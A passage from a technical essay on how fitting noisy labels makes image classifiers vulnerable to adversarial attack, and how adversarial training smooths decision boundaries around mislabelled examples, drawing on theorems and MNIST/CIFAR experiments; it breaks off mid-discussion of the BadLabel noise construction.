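In the remaining cases, every ball contains a mislabelled example z. Any other input x in the same ball is within 2ρ of z by the triangle inequality, because both lie within ρ of the centre. The two inputs have the same true class, but the classifier predicts the wrong label at z. An attacker who can move inputs by up to 2ρ can therefore move x to z and change the prediction. This works for every input in the balls, which hold at least a share c₁ of the data.

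Suppose there are 100 separate balls, each holding 0.9% of the data, so that c₁ and c₂ are both 0.9. With a noise rate of 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the condition is

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{100}{0.05\times 0.9}\,\ln\frac{100}{0.01}\ \approx\ 2{,}222\times 9.21\ \approx\ 20{,}500$$

About 1,000 of these labels are wrong, or roughly nine per ball. A classifier that fits them all has an adversarial error of at least 90%, although 95% of its training labels are correct. At a noise rate of 0.5%, the same guarantee takes ten times as many samples, about 205,000.

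Memorising wrong labels need not reduce natural accuracy. Suppose a classifier predicts the true class everywhere except exactly at the mislabelled training points. If the inputs vary continuously, a new input has zero probability of landing on one of those points, so the natural error is zero, while the adversarial error is at least 90%. Theorists use the term "benign overfitting" for a model that fits noisy training data exactly and still predicts new data well. The title of the 2020 paper is a question about how benign such overfitting is.

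### What low adversarial error implies

The theorem also implies that, if its conditions hold, a trained classifier with an adversarial error below c₁ at radius 2ρ has very probably left some wrong label unfitted. In the example, an adversarial error below 45% would mean that fewer than 50 balls contain a fitted wrong label, so the classifier would have fitted none of the wrong labels in more than half of the balls.

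Adversarial training lowers the adversarial error directly, so under these conditions it can succeed only by leaving some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network did this in an MNIST experiment with random labels. But the inference requires robustness at a radius as large as 2ρ and balls that each contain a mislabelled example. It doesn't rule out all overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that overfitting in adversarial training can be harmless when there is enough data and signal.

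### Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10

To observe the effect, Sanyal and colleagues built a two-class problem, toy-MNIST, from one image of a 0 and one image of a 1. Every example is a copy of one of the two images with Gaussian noise of variance σ² added to each pixel. They flipped a share η of the labels in a training set of 4,000 examples and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD at ε = 64/255.

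The result depended on the variance:

- At σ² = 0.1, the copies of each digit were so alike that the network could not memorise the wrong labels. Training error was high, and test error and adversarial error were both low.
- At σ² = 0.5, the network used the pixel noise to tell individual copies apart and fitted every label. Test error rose with the noise rate, and adversarial error rose further.
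- At σ² = 0.3, the network ignored the wrong labels when there were few of them, and both errors were zero. Once it began to memorise them at higher noise rates, adversarial error rose rapidly while test error stayed very low.

The middle case is the most informative because the network became vulnerable to attack when memorisation began, even though its test accuracy barely changed.

The researchers also projected the activations of the last hidden layer onto two dimensions. Most of the adversarial examples lay close to training examples mislabelled as the opposite class. For example, perturbed 0s that the network now classified as 1 lay next to 0s mislabelled as 1. Some of this closeness is expected, because the network computes the class scores directly from this layer and gives both groups the same prediction. The timing is better evidence. By iteration 20, the network classified the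 correctly labelled examples well but had not fitted the wrong labels. There were far fewer adversarial examples at that point than at iteration 160, when it had fitted them all. Stopping early, before the second phase of learning, therefore reduced both vulnerability and memorisation.

The theorem does not fully explain these results because the examples are too far apart. At σ² = 0.3, before any clipping of pixel values, two noisy copies of the same digit differ by more than 64/255 in about three-quarters of their pixels, so no permitted change could turn a test image into a mislabelled training image. The attack must have reached inputs that the network misclassified well away from the mislabelled images, which agrees with what Gamba and colleagues found around mislabelled images in large networks.

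On the full MNIST dataset, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to varying shares of the training images and trained a network with four convolutional layers. They repeated this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19. In every experiment, adversarial error rose sharply as label noise increased, while natural test error grew much more slowly.

The perturbations were sometimes tiny. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reports an adversarial error of 80% for DenseNet-121, read from published curves, at a noise rate of 0.1 and a radius of 0.004. That radius is about one step on the 255-step brightness scale. At a noise rate of 0.7, a quarter of that radius was enough for the same error.

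### A more general law

Paleka and Sanyal considered two of the theorem's assumptions extremely strong. It is unclear why real images should fall into a few balls that each hold a good share of the data, or why each ball should contain only one class. On CIFAR-10, they found that distances between images of the same class were similar to distances between images of different classes, which suggests that single-class balls of a useful size may not exist.

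Their own theorem drops both assumptions. Choose any bounded, closed region C of input space, and let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ needed to cover it. If

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{P(C)\,\eta}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits the noisy training set has an adversarial error of at least P(C)/4 at radius 2ρ.

The factor of a quarter comes from halving twice. With two classes, one of them makes up at least half of the data in C, and the proof uses only that class. It then discards every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the class. There are at most N such balls, so together they hold at most half of it. By the same argument as before, each remaining ball is dense enough to receive a mislabelled example of the chosen class. The balls may also contain the other class without affecting the argument.

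This law has better assumptions and handles balls of unequal weight better. A few nearly empty balls would make c₂ very small and the earlier sample requirement very large. But the new law's constants are worse. For the 100 equal balls in the example, it requires about 176,000 samples instead of 20,500 and guarantees only that the adversarial error is at least 22.5%.

### Too many samples in high dimensions

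The covering number is the main obstacle to applying either theorem to images. If distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, a ball of radius 0.1 is a cube with sides of 0.2, and covering the unit cube takes five of them along each dimension. MNIST images have 784 dimensions, so they require 5⁷⁸⁴ cubes, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Paleka and Sanyal used a rougher formula and put the required number of samples at more than 10⁷⁸⁴, whereas MNIST has 60,000 training images.

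Real images fill only a small part of the cube, so a surface with far fewer dimensions might be a better comparison. Paleka and Sanyal tested this idea against the DenseNet-121 curves. If the data had k effective dimensions, the covering number would grow like (1/ρ)ᵏ, and a radius four times smaller would require 4ᵏ times as many mislabelled examples for the same adversarial error. In the experiment, a noise rate seven times higher was enough. Solving 4ᵏ = 7 gives k ≈ 1.4, which is implausibly low for the images in CIFAR-10.

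Another of their results shows that a better proof cannot remove the problem without further assumptions. They took inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, with the true class depending on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½, and allowed perturbations of length up to ¼. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so even with 1.01ᵈ training points, nearly all of the sphere is more than ¼ away from any mislabelled one. A classifier that is wrong only at the mislabelled points fits every training label, and its adversarial error still tends to zero as d grows. In 3,072 dimensions, 1.01ᵈ is about 19 trillion samples, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10.

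A classifier can therefore, in principle, memorise many wrong labels without harm. The damage in the experiments must come from some property that real networks share and this artificial classifier lacks.

### The T-shaped classifier

Paleka and Sanyal suggest that the missing factor is the shape of the regions that networks form around wrong labels. They illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a plane, where points on the left half belong to class 0 and points on the right half to class 1, with a gap in between. One kind of classifier fits a class 0 point mislabelled as class 1 by changing its prediction only at that point. Another kind predicts class 1 throughout a T-shaped region. The narrow stem of the T meets the line at the mislabelled point, and its wide head extends above the neighbouring points without touching the line.

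Suppose the line is 100 units long, there are five such mislabelled points, and the attacker can move a point by 0.1. With the first kind of classifier, only points within 0.1 of a mislabelled one are attackable. They cover 5 × 0.2 = 1 unit, or 1% of the line. With T-shaped regions, suppose each head extends 4 units to each side at a height below 0.1. An attacker can then push any point under a head up into the wrong class. If the heads don't overlap, they cover 5 × 8 = 40 units, or 40% of the line. Both classifiers have perfect accuracy on new points, which almost never fall on a stem. In the formal version, only about 1/η training examples are needed to make a constant share of the data attackable, whereas for the first kind of classifier the share shrinks in proportion to the attack radius.

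The attack on the toy-MNIST images could not reach the mislabelled examples themselves, but the region the network classifies wrongly may still pass close to many images, in directions in which natural images hardly vary. Test images would then rarely fall in that region, but an attack would find it easily because it searches every direction.

To test whether networks form such regions, Paleka and Sanyal used 50 points in three dimensions. The points were spread widely along the first axis, which determined the class, less widely along the second, and hardly at all along the third. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels and trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 units until it fitted all 50 labels. In the plane of the data, only small areas around the mislabelled points could be attacked at a radius of 0.04. But the network predicted one class almost everywhere on the parallel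 plane 0.04 above, and the other class almost everywhere on the plane 0.04 below. A step of less than 0.04 along the third axis could therefore change the prediction for any point in the plane, so the adversarial error was 100%. They found the same pattern in three runs, each with its own sample.

The experiment shows that such regions can arise in ordinary training, but it used only 50 points in three dimensions, so its data was much smaller and lower-dimensional than CIFAR-10. For the general case, Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that the number of samples needed by networks with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the dimension and the number of hidden units.

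### Human errors do less harm

The theorems above assume that noise hits every example with the same probability. Paleka and Sanyal proved that a malicious annotator who chooses which labels to corrupt has only a limited advantage over such noise. Suppose the most damaging choice of points to mislabel makes a constant share of the data attackable. Uniform noise at the same rate then makes at least half that share attackable if the attack radius doubles and the training set grows by a logarithmic factor. With enough samples, random wrong labels land in most of the places that the annotator would have picked. The last few places take many extra samples to reach because random labels often land in places already covered.

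Label noise can also do much less harm than uniform noise does. In one construction, half of the data lies in a few dense intervals and the other half is spread thinly over many others. Uniform noise puts wrong labels into all the dense intervals, and every classifier that fits them has an adversarial error of at least 1/8. If the same expected number of wrong labels falls only on the thin half, each one makes only the few inputs around it easy to attack, and some classifier fits them all with a very small adversarial error. Human labelling mistakes may resemble the second case, since people tend to mislabel unusual images.

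Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on the human labels of CIFAR-10N, using the version with about 9% errors, and on those of its CIFAR-100 counterpart, which has about 40%. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the original labels and on labels with uniform noise at matching rates. All the networks were trained until they fitted every training label. Under PGD attacks, uniform noise produced higher adversarial error than human noise on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

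Images that people had mislabelled also had higher memorisation scores than their class average, meaning that a network did worse on them when they were missing from its training set. This fits the explanation that human errors concentrate on unusual images, but doesn't prove it. Human errors also differ from uniform noise in which wrong class they assign, and the experiment did not separate this effect from the effect of which images are mislabelled. Either way, results from uniformly flipped labels probably overstate how much ordinary annotation errors contribute to adversarial vulnerability.

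### Linear models

In a linear model, we can calculate exactly how fitting noise creates vulnerability. Hao and Zhang (2024) studied regression in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, where the label is a number equal to xᵀθ plus random noise of variance σ². With more dimensions than examples, many weight vectors fit the noisy labels exactly, and the minimum-norm estimator θ̂ is the shortest of them.

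A perturbation of length α can change the prediction of a linear model by at most α‖θ̂‖, and it achieves this when it points along θ̂. The standard risk is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free value xᵀθ, and the adversarial risk is the same quantity after the worst perturbation. Averaged over the true weights and the noise in the labels, they satisfy

$$\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2+R_{\text{std}}\ \le\ R_{\text{adv}}\ \le\ 2\big(\alpha^2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta\|^2+R_{\text{std}}\big)$$

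A model can predict well and still be fragile if its weight vector is long. Hao and Zhang proved that this happens when overfitting is benign. As the number of examples n grows, the standard risk tends to zero while the adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed α, provided the noise is not too small.

Nearby inputs become easy to attack because the model memorises wrong labels using the many directions along which inputs vary only a little. Let T be the total variance of the inputs in these directions. Different inputs' components in these directions are almost at right angles to each other, and each has a squared length of about T. To fit a noise value ξ on one example, the model can add ξ/T times that example's component to its weights. This hardly changes predictions for other inputs, but it adds ξ²/T to the squared length of the weight vector. Fitting n examples adds about nσ²/T,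 where σ² is the variance of the noise.

For example, with 10,000 examples, a noise variance of 0.25, and a million such directions with a total variance of 1, the added weights have a squared length of about 2,500, so their length is about 50. They shift the prediction on a typical new input by only about 0.05, but a perturbation of length 0.1 can shift it by 5. If the labels contain no noise, the fitted weight vector is a projection of the true one, so it can't be longer and the model stays robust, which means the vulnerability in this setting comes entirely from fitting noise.

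Ridge regression, which penalises long weight vectors, helps only partly. Under further conditions, chiefly that neither the variances nor the true weights fall off too quickly across directions, Hao and Zhang showed that no penalty strength keeps the adversarial risk bounded while letting the standard risk shrink as fast as it would without the penalty. If either falls off quickly, keeping only the first few directions can give both good accuracy and robustness. They also extended the main result to very wide two-layer networks whose weights barely change during training.

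These proofs need more input dimensions than training examples, as does almost all work on benign overfitting in neural networks, according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026). CIFAR-10 has far more training images than dimensions, so the proofs don't cover it. Real networks also seldom overfit as harmlessly as the theory assumes. *Deep lifts* (2026) describes the typical outcome on noisy data as "tempered overfitting", in which the error on new data stays above the best achievable level. Memorising noise therefore usually lowers natural accuracy somewhat too, as in the MNIST runs of Baygorrea and Gomes.

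### Vulnerability without wrong labels

Unlike the linear models, deep networks are vulnerable to attack even when the training data has few wrong labels. Sanyal and colleagues conclude that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust, and they point to the features it learns as a second cause of its vulnerability.

One example shows how the choice of representation can determine whether wrong labels cause adversarial error. The inputs lie on a number line, each within ¼ of a whole number, and the true class depends on whether the number of 1s among certain binary digits of that whole number is odd or even. A classifier that first rounds the input and then checks those digits gives the same answer throughout each interval, so it cannot fit a single flipped label among correct ones. With enough data it learns the true rule, with zero natural error and zero adversarial error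 for perturbations below ¼. A classifier built from arbitrary intervals can isolate individual points, so it can fit every wrong label and still have zero natural error. But with enough training examples its adversarial error is at least 10%, however small the permitted perturbation.

Representation also affected robustness in their experiments without added noise. They trained three small networks on clean two-dimensional data arranged in separate blobs. The networks' decision boundaries were simpler than those of a nearest-neighbour rule and ran closer to the data, which made the networks easier to attack. On CIFAR-100, whose classes fall into broader groups, they trained one ResNet-50 to predict the groups directly and another to predict the detailed classes, then added up the second network's class scores within each group. The second network had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation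 size tested. Training on detailed labels also improved robustness on a subset of ImageNet with 60 detailed classes in 10 groups. The broad labels were as correct as the detailed ones, so the difference in robustness presumably came from the features the networks learned.

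## How does adversarial training smooth the boundary around a mislabelled example?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the smoothing to the correctly labelled examples around the mislabelled one. Under ordinary label noise, a cat labelled "dog" has many correctly labelled cats near it and few mislabelled ones. For each correctly labelled cat, PGD searches the perturbation ball for the point where the network assigns the lowest probability to "cat", and the next update trains the network to predict "cat" there. Over many updates, this keeps the prediction constant around the correctly labelled cats. The network also trains on perturbed copies of the mislabelled cat, labelled "dog", but the copies of correctly labelled cats outnumber them. This makes it hard for the network to form a separate "dog" region, so it keeps predicting "cat" near the mislabelled example.

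There is good evidence that adversarial training flattens predictions near training points. It is less clear that correctly labelled neighbours stop the network from fitting the wrong label. That depends on whether the perturbation balls of neighbouring examples overlap, and on CIFAR-10 they almost never overlap at the usual radius.

### A penalty on steep predictions

The flattening follows from the loss itself. Let δ be a perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most ε. If ε is small, the loss at the perturbed input is roughly

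$$\ell(x+\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(x)+\sum_j \delta_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_j}$$

Each term of the sum is largest when δⱼ has size ε and the same sign as the derivative, and it then equals ε times the derivative's absolute value. Adding up the terms gives

$$\max_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(x+\delta)\ \approx\ \ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x \ell(x)\big\|_1$$

where the norm is the sum of the absolute values of all the derivatives. To first order, adversarial training therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus ε times the steepness of the loss around each training input. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, derive this for other ways of measuring perturbations too, with a different norm in each case. *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (2020) has a proof in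 a few lines.

Training on randomly perturbed inputs would have a much weaker effect, because random changes to the pixels mostly cancel. If the loss is equally sensitive to all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, random changes of ±ε typically shift it only about 1/55 as much as an attack does.

With two classes, we can see how the penalty acts on a wrong label. Let z be the score of the given label minus the score of the other class, and p the probability of the given label. The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and the penalty becomes

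$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)\,\big\|\nabla_x z\big\|_1$$

Suppose the last factor is 30 and ε is 8/255, so an attack can shift z by about 0.94. A correctly labelled cat with z = 2 has a loss of 0.13 and a penalty of 0.11. A mislabelled cat that the network still classifies as a cat, with z = −2, has a loss of 2.13 and a penalty of 0.83. Flattening the scores lowers both penalties, so even the mislabelled example pushes the network towards flatter predictions as long as the network hasn't fitted it.

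The approximation breaks down once the network has confidently memorised a wrong label, because p is then close to 1 and the penalty almost disappears, however narrow the region around the example is. A flat-topped "dog" region with steep sides has no slope at its centre. The true adversarial loss is still high if the region is narrower than the ball, because a search with several steps can get past the edge. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) states more generally that the gradient form holds when the curvature of the loss is negligible. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also warn that higher-order terms can dominate for perturbations of finite size, although the first-order term was larger in their experiments.

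Training on the gradient penalty alone should therefore give less protection than PGD. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared the two on CIFAR-10 with the original labels in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. They searched a ball of radius 0.031 (about 8/255) around each test image for the point where the network's outputs changed most per unit of pixel change, then averaged these maximum rates across the images.

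| Training | Average steepness | Natural test accuracy | Robust test accuracy (10-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 425.71 | 93.81% | 0.00% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 28.53 | 80.74% | 21.32% |
| PGD-AT | 26.23 | 83.51% | 43.51% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.05 | 84.46% | 48.58% |

PGD-AT made the network about a sixteenth as steep as standard training did. The gradient penalty achieved nearly the same average steepness but only half the robust accuracy. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) also concludes that penalising the input gradient does not protect well enough against multi-step attacks. It proves that one form of adversarial training is equivalent to a stronger penalty on the largest factor by which any small perturbation can stretch the network's outputs. The proof requires the ball of allowed perturbations to be so small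 that the network is linear inside it.

The m/L bound also means that steepness limits how small a region of wrong predictions can be. If the slope L falls by a factor of sixteen, fitting the wrong label with the same margin m takes a region about sixteen times as wide. A smoother network must therefore either predict the wrong label across a wide region or leave it unfitted, and the flattening alone doesn't determine which.

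### Three points on a line

A one-dimensional example shows when neighbours rule out the wide region. Two correctly labelled cats are at −0.1 and 0.1 on a line, and a cat mislabelled as a dog is at 0. An example is robustly fitted if the classifier predicts its given label everywhere within ε of it, including the end points. Otherwise, it counts as one robust error. This is the 0–1 loss, which ignores confidence.

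Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, proved an exact formula for this loss with two classes. If A is the region where the classifier predicts one of them, then

$$R_{\text{robust}}(A)\ =\ R(A)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$$

R is the ordinary error, and the last term is the share of examples that are correctly classified but lie within ε of the other class's region. TRADES is based on the same split of the robust error. Applying this rule to different "dog" regions gives the following counts.

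| ε | "Dog" region | Mislabelled example | Correct neighbours | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | none | not fitted | both robust | 1 |
| 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.05 | robustly fitted | both robust | 0 |
| 0.06 | none | not fitted | both robust | 1 |
| 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.04, without the end points | fitted, but not robustly | both robust | 1 |
| 0.06 | −0.06 to 0.06 | robustly fitted | both lost | 2 |
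| 0.10 | none | not fitted | both robust | 1 |
| 0.10 | −0.02 to 0.02 | fitted, but not robustly | both lost | 3 |
| 0.10 | −0.10 to 0.10 | robustly fitted | both lost | 2 |

At ε = 0.04, the three balls are separate, and the best classifier fits all three labels. Adversarial training then rewards memorising the wrong label, provided the region is wide enough. At ε = 0.06, the balls overlap. The wrong label can't be fitted robustly without losing the neighbours, but a region that stops short of their balls costs nothing extra. The robust error is 1 with or without it, so the loss gives the network no reason to remove the region or to create it. Only at ε = 0.1 do the neighbours' balls reach the mislabelled point itself, and any region containing that point loses both neighbours. (Bungert and colleagues leave out the edge of the ball, in which case a "dog" region consisting of the single point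 0 would survive even here.)

In general, if the nearest correct examples are a distance d away, overlap begins at ε = d/2, and the wrong region starts to increase the training loss at ε = d. The majority argument follows from geometry alone only if ε is at least d.

Real training uses cross-entropy, which gives the same thresholds but adds a loss of confidence. At ε = 0.06, the strip from 0.04 to 0.06 lies in the balls of both the mislabelled cat and its right-hand neighbour, and there is a matching strip on the left. Let q be the probability of "cat" in these strips. The worst-case losses of the three examples add up to at least

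$$-2\log q-\log(1-q)$$

which is smallest at q = 2/3. With k correct neighbours, the best value is k/(k + 1), or 0.9 for nine of them. The neighbours' balls may overlap different parts of the mislabelled example's ball, since its loss depends on the worst point anywhere in that ball. This is the majority argument in numbers, because the more neighbours there are, the more firmly the network should predict "cat" in the overlaps.

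Between −0.04 and 0.04, however, the probability of "cat" can take any value up to 2/3 without raising the total, so the network may still predict "dog" at the mislabelled point. At ε = 0.1, the total is lowest only when the probability is 2/3 everywhere from −0.1 to 0.1, so the "dog" region disappears.

### Shorter boundaries

The term Per in the formula is a kind of perimeter. It is the amount of data in a strip of width ε along the decision boundary, divided by ε. For small ε, this is close to the boundary's length weighted by data density. An isolated region adds boundary in the middle of one class, where the data is dense, so it raises Per.

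*Adversarial Classification* (2020) derives how the best boundary moves as ε grows from zero. The boundary approximately follows a mean curvature flow, in which each point moves inwards at a speed equal to the curvature there, with an added drift towards sparser data. Without the drift, a circle of radius R in the plane shrinks at speed 1/R and vanishes after time R²/2, so a circle half as wide disappears in a quarter of the time. *A mean curvature flow arising in adversarial training* (Bungert, Laux and Stinson, 2024) proves the connection beyond very small ε, for a modified training scheme that proceeds in many small steps.

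This result supports the claim that adversarial training generally tends to shorten the decision boundary, but it doesn't prove the stronger claim that training removes small regions around wrong labels. The theory assumes smooth data densities instead of a finite training set, and the flow starts from the best possible classifier for unperturbed data. Under uniform noise at moderate rates, that classifier already predicts the true class everywhere, so it has no isolated regions to remove.

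A smooth boundary can still be complex. Sanyal and colleagues observed that adversarial training produces more complex decision boundaries than standard training. This is compatible with smoothing because the perimeter includes only the parts of the boundary near data. The boundary may have to bend a great deal through the empty space between examples to stay ε away from those on both sides.

### Evidence from two dimensions

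To show the smoothing, Zhu and colleagues generated 23 random points in a unit square, divided them into two classes and mislabelled two points. They trained a small network with five linear layers for 1,000 iterations, once with standard training and four times with adversarial training. The adversarial runs used one, two, three and four PGD steps respectively, all with ε = 0.08 and a step size of 0.02.

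Standard training produced a small region of wrong predictions around each mislabelled point. With adversarial training, these regions shrank as the number of PGD steps increased, and disappeared at four steps. If PGD starts at the training point, one step can reach only 0.02 away, and it takes all four to reach the edge of the ball. The experiment therefore mainly varied how much of the ball the attack could search, which is close to varying ε.

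The picture agrees with the explanation, but the neighbours' balls may not have been enough to cause it. If the other 22 points are spread evenly over the square, a mislabelled point has on average about two of them within 0.16, close enough for the balls to overlap. The chance that at least one lies within 0.08, so that its ball covers the mislabelled point, is only a little over 40%, and such a neighbour helps only if its label is different. The typical case is therefore like ε = 0.06 on the line, where the loss would allow a small region. Since both regions vanished, the network's bias towards simple functions probably contributed. The experiment has only 23 points and two wrong labels, so it illustrates the effect but can't separate these causes.

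### Uncertainty around mislabelled images

Nobody can draw such a picture for CIFAR-10, so Zhu and colleagues measured the network's uncertainty near mislabelled images. They used entropy, which for a single prediction is

$$H=-\sum_{c} p_c\log p_c$$

ResNet-18 networks were trained for 100 epochs with symmetric label noise at rates of 0.2 and 0.4. During training, the entropy of the predictions was averaged over 100 random points in the ball of radius 0.031 around each mislabelled image. Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and with ten classes it reaches its maximum of log 10, about 2.3, when all are equally likely.

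At the same noise rate, entropy was higher under adversarial training than under standard training throughout. After epoch 60, when the learning rate fell for the second time, entropy dropped quickly in the standard networks but stayed high in the adversarially trained ones. Entropy was also generally higher under adversarial training when the points were found by a single PGD step instead of chosen at random.

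Zhu and colleagues take this as confirmation that adversarial training keeps the network from forming confident regions around wrong labels. Their interpretation is reasonable for the standard networks, whose entropy fell as they memorised. The high entropy of the other networks is harder to interpret, because adversarial training may make a network less confident around every image. Dong and colleagues give a reason to expect this. Some correctly labelled images naturally lie close to the boundary, and a network can't easily assign the given label a probability near 1 throughout their balls.

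The measurement covered only the area around mislabelled images, so it can't distinguish a general loss of confidence from an effect of wrong labels. Entropy also doesn't show which class the network predicts. If an image is wrongly labelled "dog", a network that gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 and spreads the rest over nine other classes has high entropy but still predicts the wrong label.

A better test would compare mislabelled and correctly labelled images of the same class within one network, and record both the predicted class and the entropy. The training accuracy curves give some indirect evidence that adversarial training affects wrong labels differently, since adversarially trained networks fit far fewer of them than of the correct labels. I therefore think the entropy result is consistent with smoothing but does not demonstrate the majority mechanism.

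### How far apart are the images?

The majority argument applies to real images only if the balls of radius ε around them overlap, which requires their centres to be at most 2ε apart. For every training image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. They then repeated the search after replacing all the labels with random ones. The datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with nine broad classes.

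| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, original labels | Smallest distance, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.231 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.125 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.012 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.000 |

The distances measured with random labels are more relevant to a mislabelled cat, because its nearest neighbours may well be other cats. With random labels, about nine in ten of the other CIFAR-10 images have a different label, so the nearest differently labelled image is usually the nearest image overall. Even then, the smallest distance is twice 2ε. A single random draw can miss the closest pair if both images get the same label, but the average distance to the nearest differently labelled image is 0.476, more than seven times 2ε, so overlaps must be very rare, if there are any.

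SVHN and Restricted ImageNet are different because they contain near-duplicates. Before computing the distances for the original labels, Yang and colleagues set aside a handful of images, including one SVHN picture that appears twice, labelled 1 and 5, and three ImageNet pictures that each appear with both cat and dog labels. No classifier can fit both labels of an identical picture. The geometric argument holds for such pairs, but they are a tiny part of the data.

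CIFAR-10 at the usual radius therefore resembles the line at ε = 0.04, where the best classifier fits the wrong label robustly. A theorem by Yang and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose that examples with different labels are always at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

$$f_i(x)=\frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big)$$

where 𝒳⁽ⁱ⁾ is the set of examples with label i, and predict the class with the smallest value. At an example, the value for its own label is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving by up to r changes each value by at most 1, so the own label's value is at most 1 and the others are at least 1. The prediction therefore holds throughout the ball, apart from possible ties at the very edge.

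Yang and colleagues use the theorem to argue that accuracy and robustness are compatible, but the theorem does not require the labels to be correct. For a training set with wrong labels, it describes a classifier that copies the given label of the nearest training image. With the random CIFAR-10 labels, r is about 0.062, so this classifier fits every random label throughout balls of twice the usual radius and has zero adversarial training error.

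Deep networks can also represent such a solution. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES reaches nearly 100% robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 with completely random labels, whereas PGD-AT fails to converge. The TRADES result shows that the geometry doesn't rule out robust memorisation. When adversarial training leaves wrong labels unfitted even though the balls don't overlap, the cause must be the network's shared weights, its capacity and the course of training.

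### Why separate balls can still compete

A network applies the same weights to every image rather than storing a separate prediction for each ball, and it may compute almost the same features for two cats that differ by 0.476 in one pixel value. The largest pixel difference is a poor measure of this similarity, because one bright spot can make two nearly identical pictures count as far apart. As in standard training, updates from the correctly labelled cats therefore also raise the "cat" score of the mislabelled one, however distant it is in pixel space. So the majority argument may hold for the network's features even though it fails for the pixels.

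Standard training still memorises wrong labels, and a further difference may be the kind of feature it can use to single out an image. Suppose a network recognises the mislabelled cat by a faint pattern that raises or lowers each of its 3,072 pixel values by 0.01. A unit with weights of +1 and −1 that match the pattern's signs responds to it with 3,072 × 0.01, or about 31. An attacker who may change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the response by about 96, which is enough to reverse the pattern. Standard training can use this pattern to memorise the label, but adversarial training gets no benefit from it. To memorise the label under adversarial training, the network would need a pattern with an average strength above 8/255, and it would have to keep that pattern separate from everything the other cats share.

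The training process works against the wrong label in a similar way. While the network still predicts "cat" for the mislabelled image, PGD raises the loss by moving the image to a point where the network gives "cat" an even higher probability. The update then pushes the network to associate "dog" with features typical of cats, and the updates from correctly labelled cats oppose it. If the network starts to rely on a faint pattern specific to that image, the next attack removes the pattern before the update is computed. With TRADES, by contrast, the given label applies to the unperturbed image, where faint patterns are intact. The network can memorise the label there first and extend the prediction to the rest of the ball afterwards. Dong and colleagues saw this order with random labels, where natural training accuracy began to rise in roughly the first 25 epochs while robust accuracy did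 not.

This account is still an inference, but it fits the earlier finding by Becker and colleagues that networks memorise fewer wrong labels when their features carry less information about individual images. A direct test would compare how well a linear layer can identify individual training images from the features of an adversarially trained network and from those of a standard one. Capacity probably matters too, since a theoretical result called the law of robustness suggests that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes many more weights than just fitting them.

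If the obstacle is a lack of robust features shared with other examples, it should also affect unusual images with correct labels, because a rare-looking dog, like a mislabelled cat, has few neighbours that support its label. Sanyal and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks failed to fit some atypical training examples with correct labels as well as mislabelled ones.

### When wrong labels cluster

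The majority argument depends on correct labels being the majority around each mislabelled example. Uniform noise at moderate rates nearly guarantees this, but other kinds of noise may not. For example, the earlier line, with ε = 0.06 and correctly labelled cats at −0.1 and 0.1, could also have three cats mislabelled "dog" at −0.03, 0 and 0.03. Predicting "cat" everywhere would then make three robust errors. A "dog" region from −0.09 to 0.09 would fit all three wrong labels robustly and make only two robust errors, at the correctly labelled cats. Adversarial training would therefore favour the "dog" region, and smoothing would spread the error almost to the correct examples instead of removing it.

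Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, constructed label noise with this property. They trained a network on clean labels and kept a score for each image-class pair. Over the course of training, the score fell furthest for the classes that the network considered least likely. They then relabelled the images with the lowest scores, giving each its lowest-scoring class. In a three-class illustration, the relabelled examples form clusters far from the true class boundaries, whereas uniform noise at the same rate leaves the wrong labels scattered.

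On CIFAR-10, this reverses the usual order of learning. With 40% of the labels flipped, the wrong labels had lower losses than the correct ones after five epochs of standard training. A cluster of similar images with the same wrong label is a shared pattern, and networks learn shared patterns first. The test accuracies below are for standard training, and "final" means the average over the last ten epochs.

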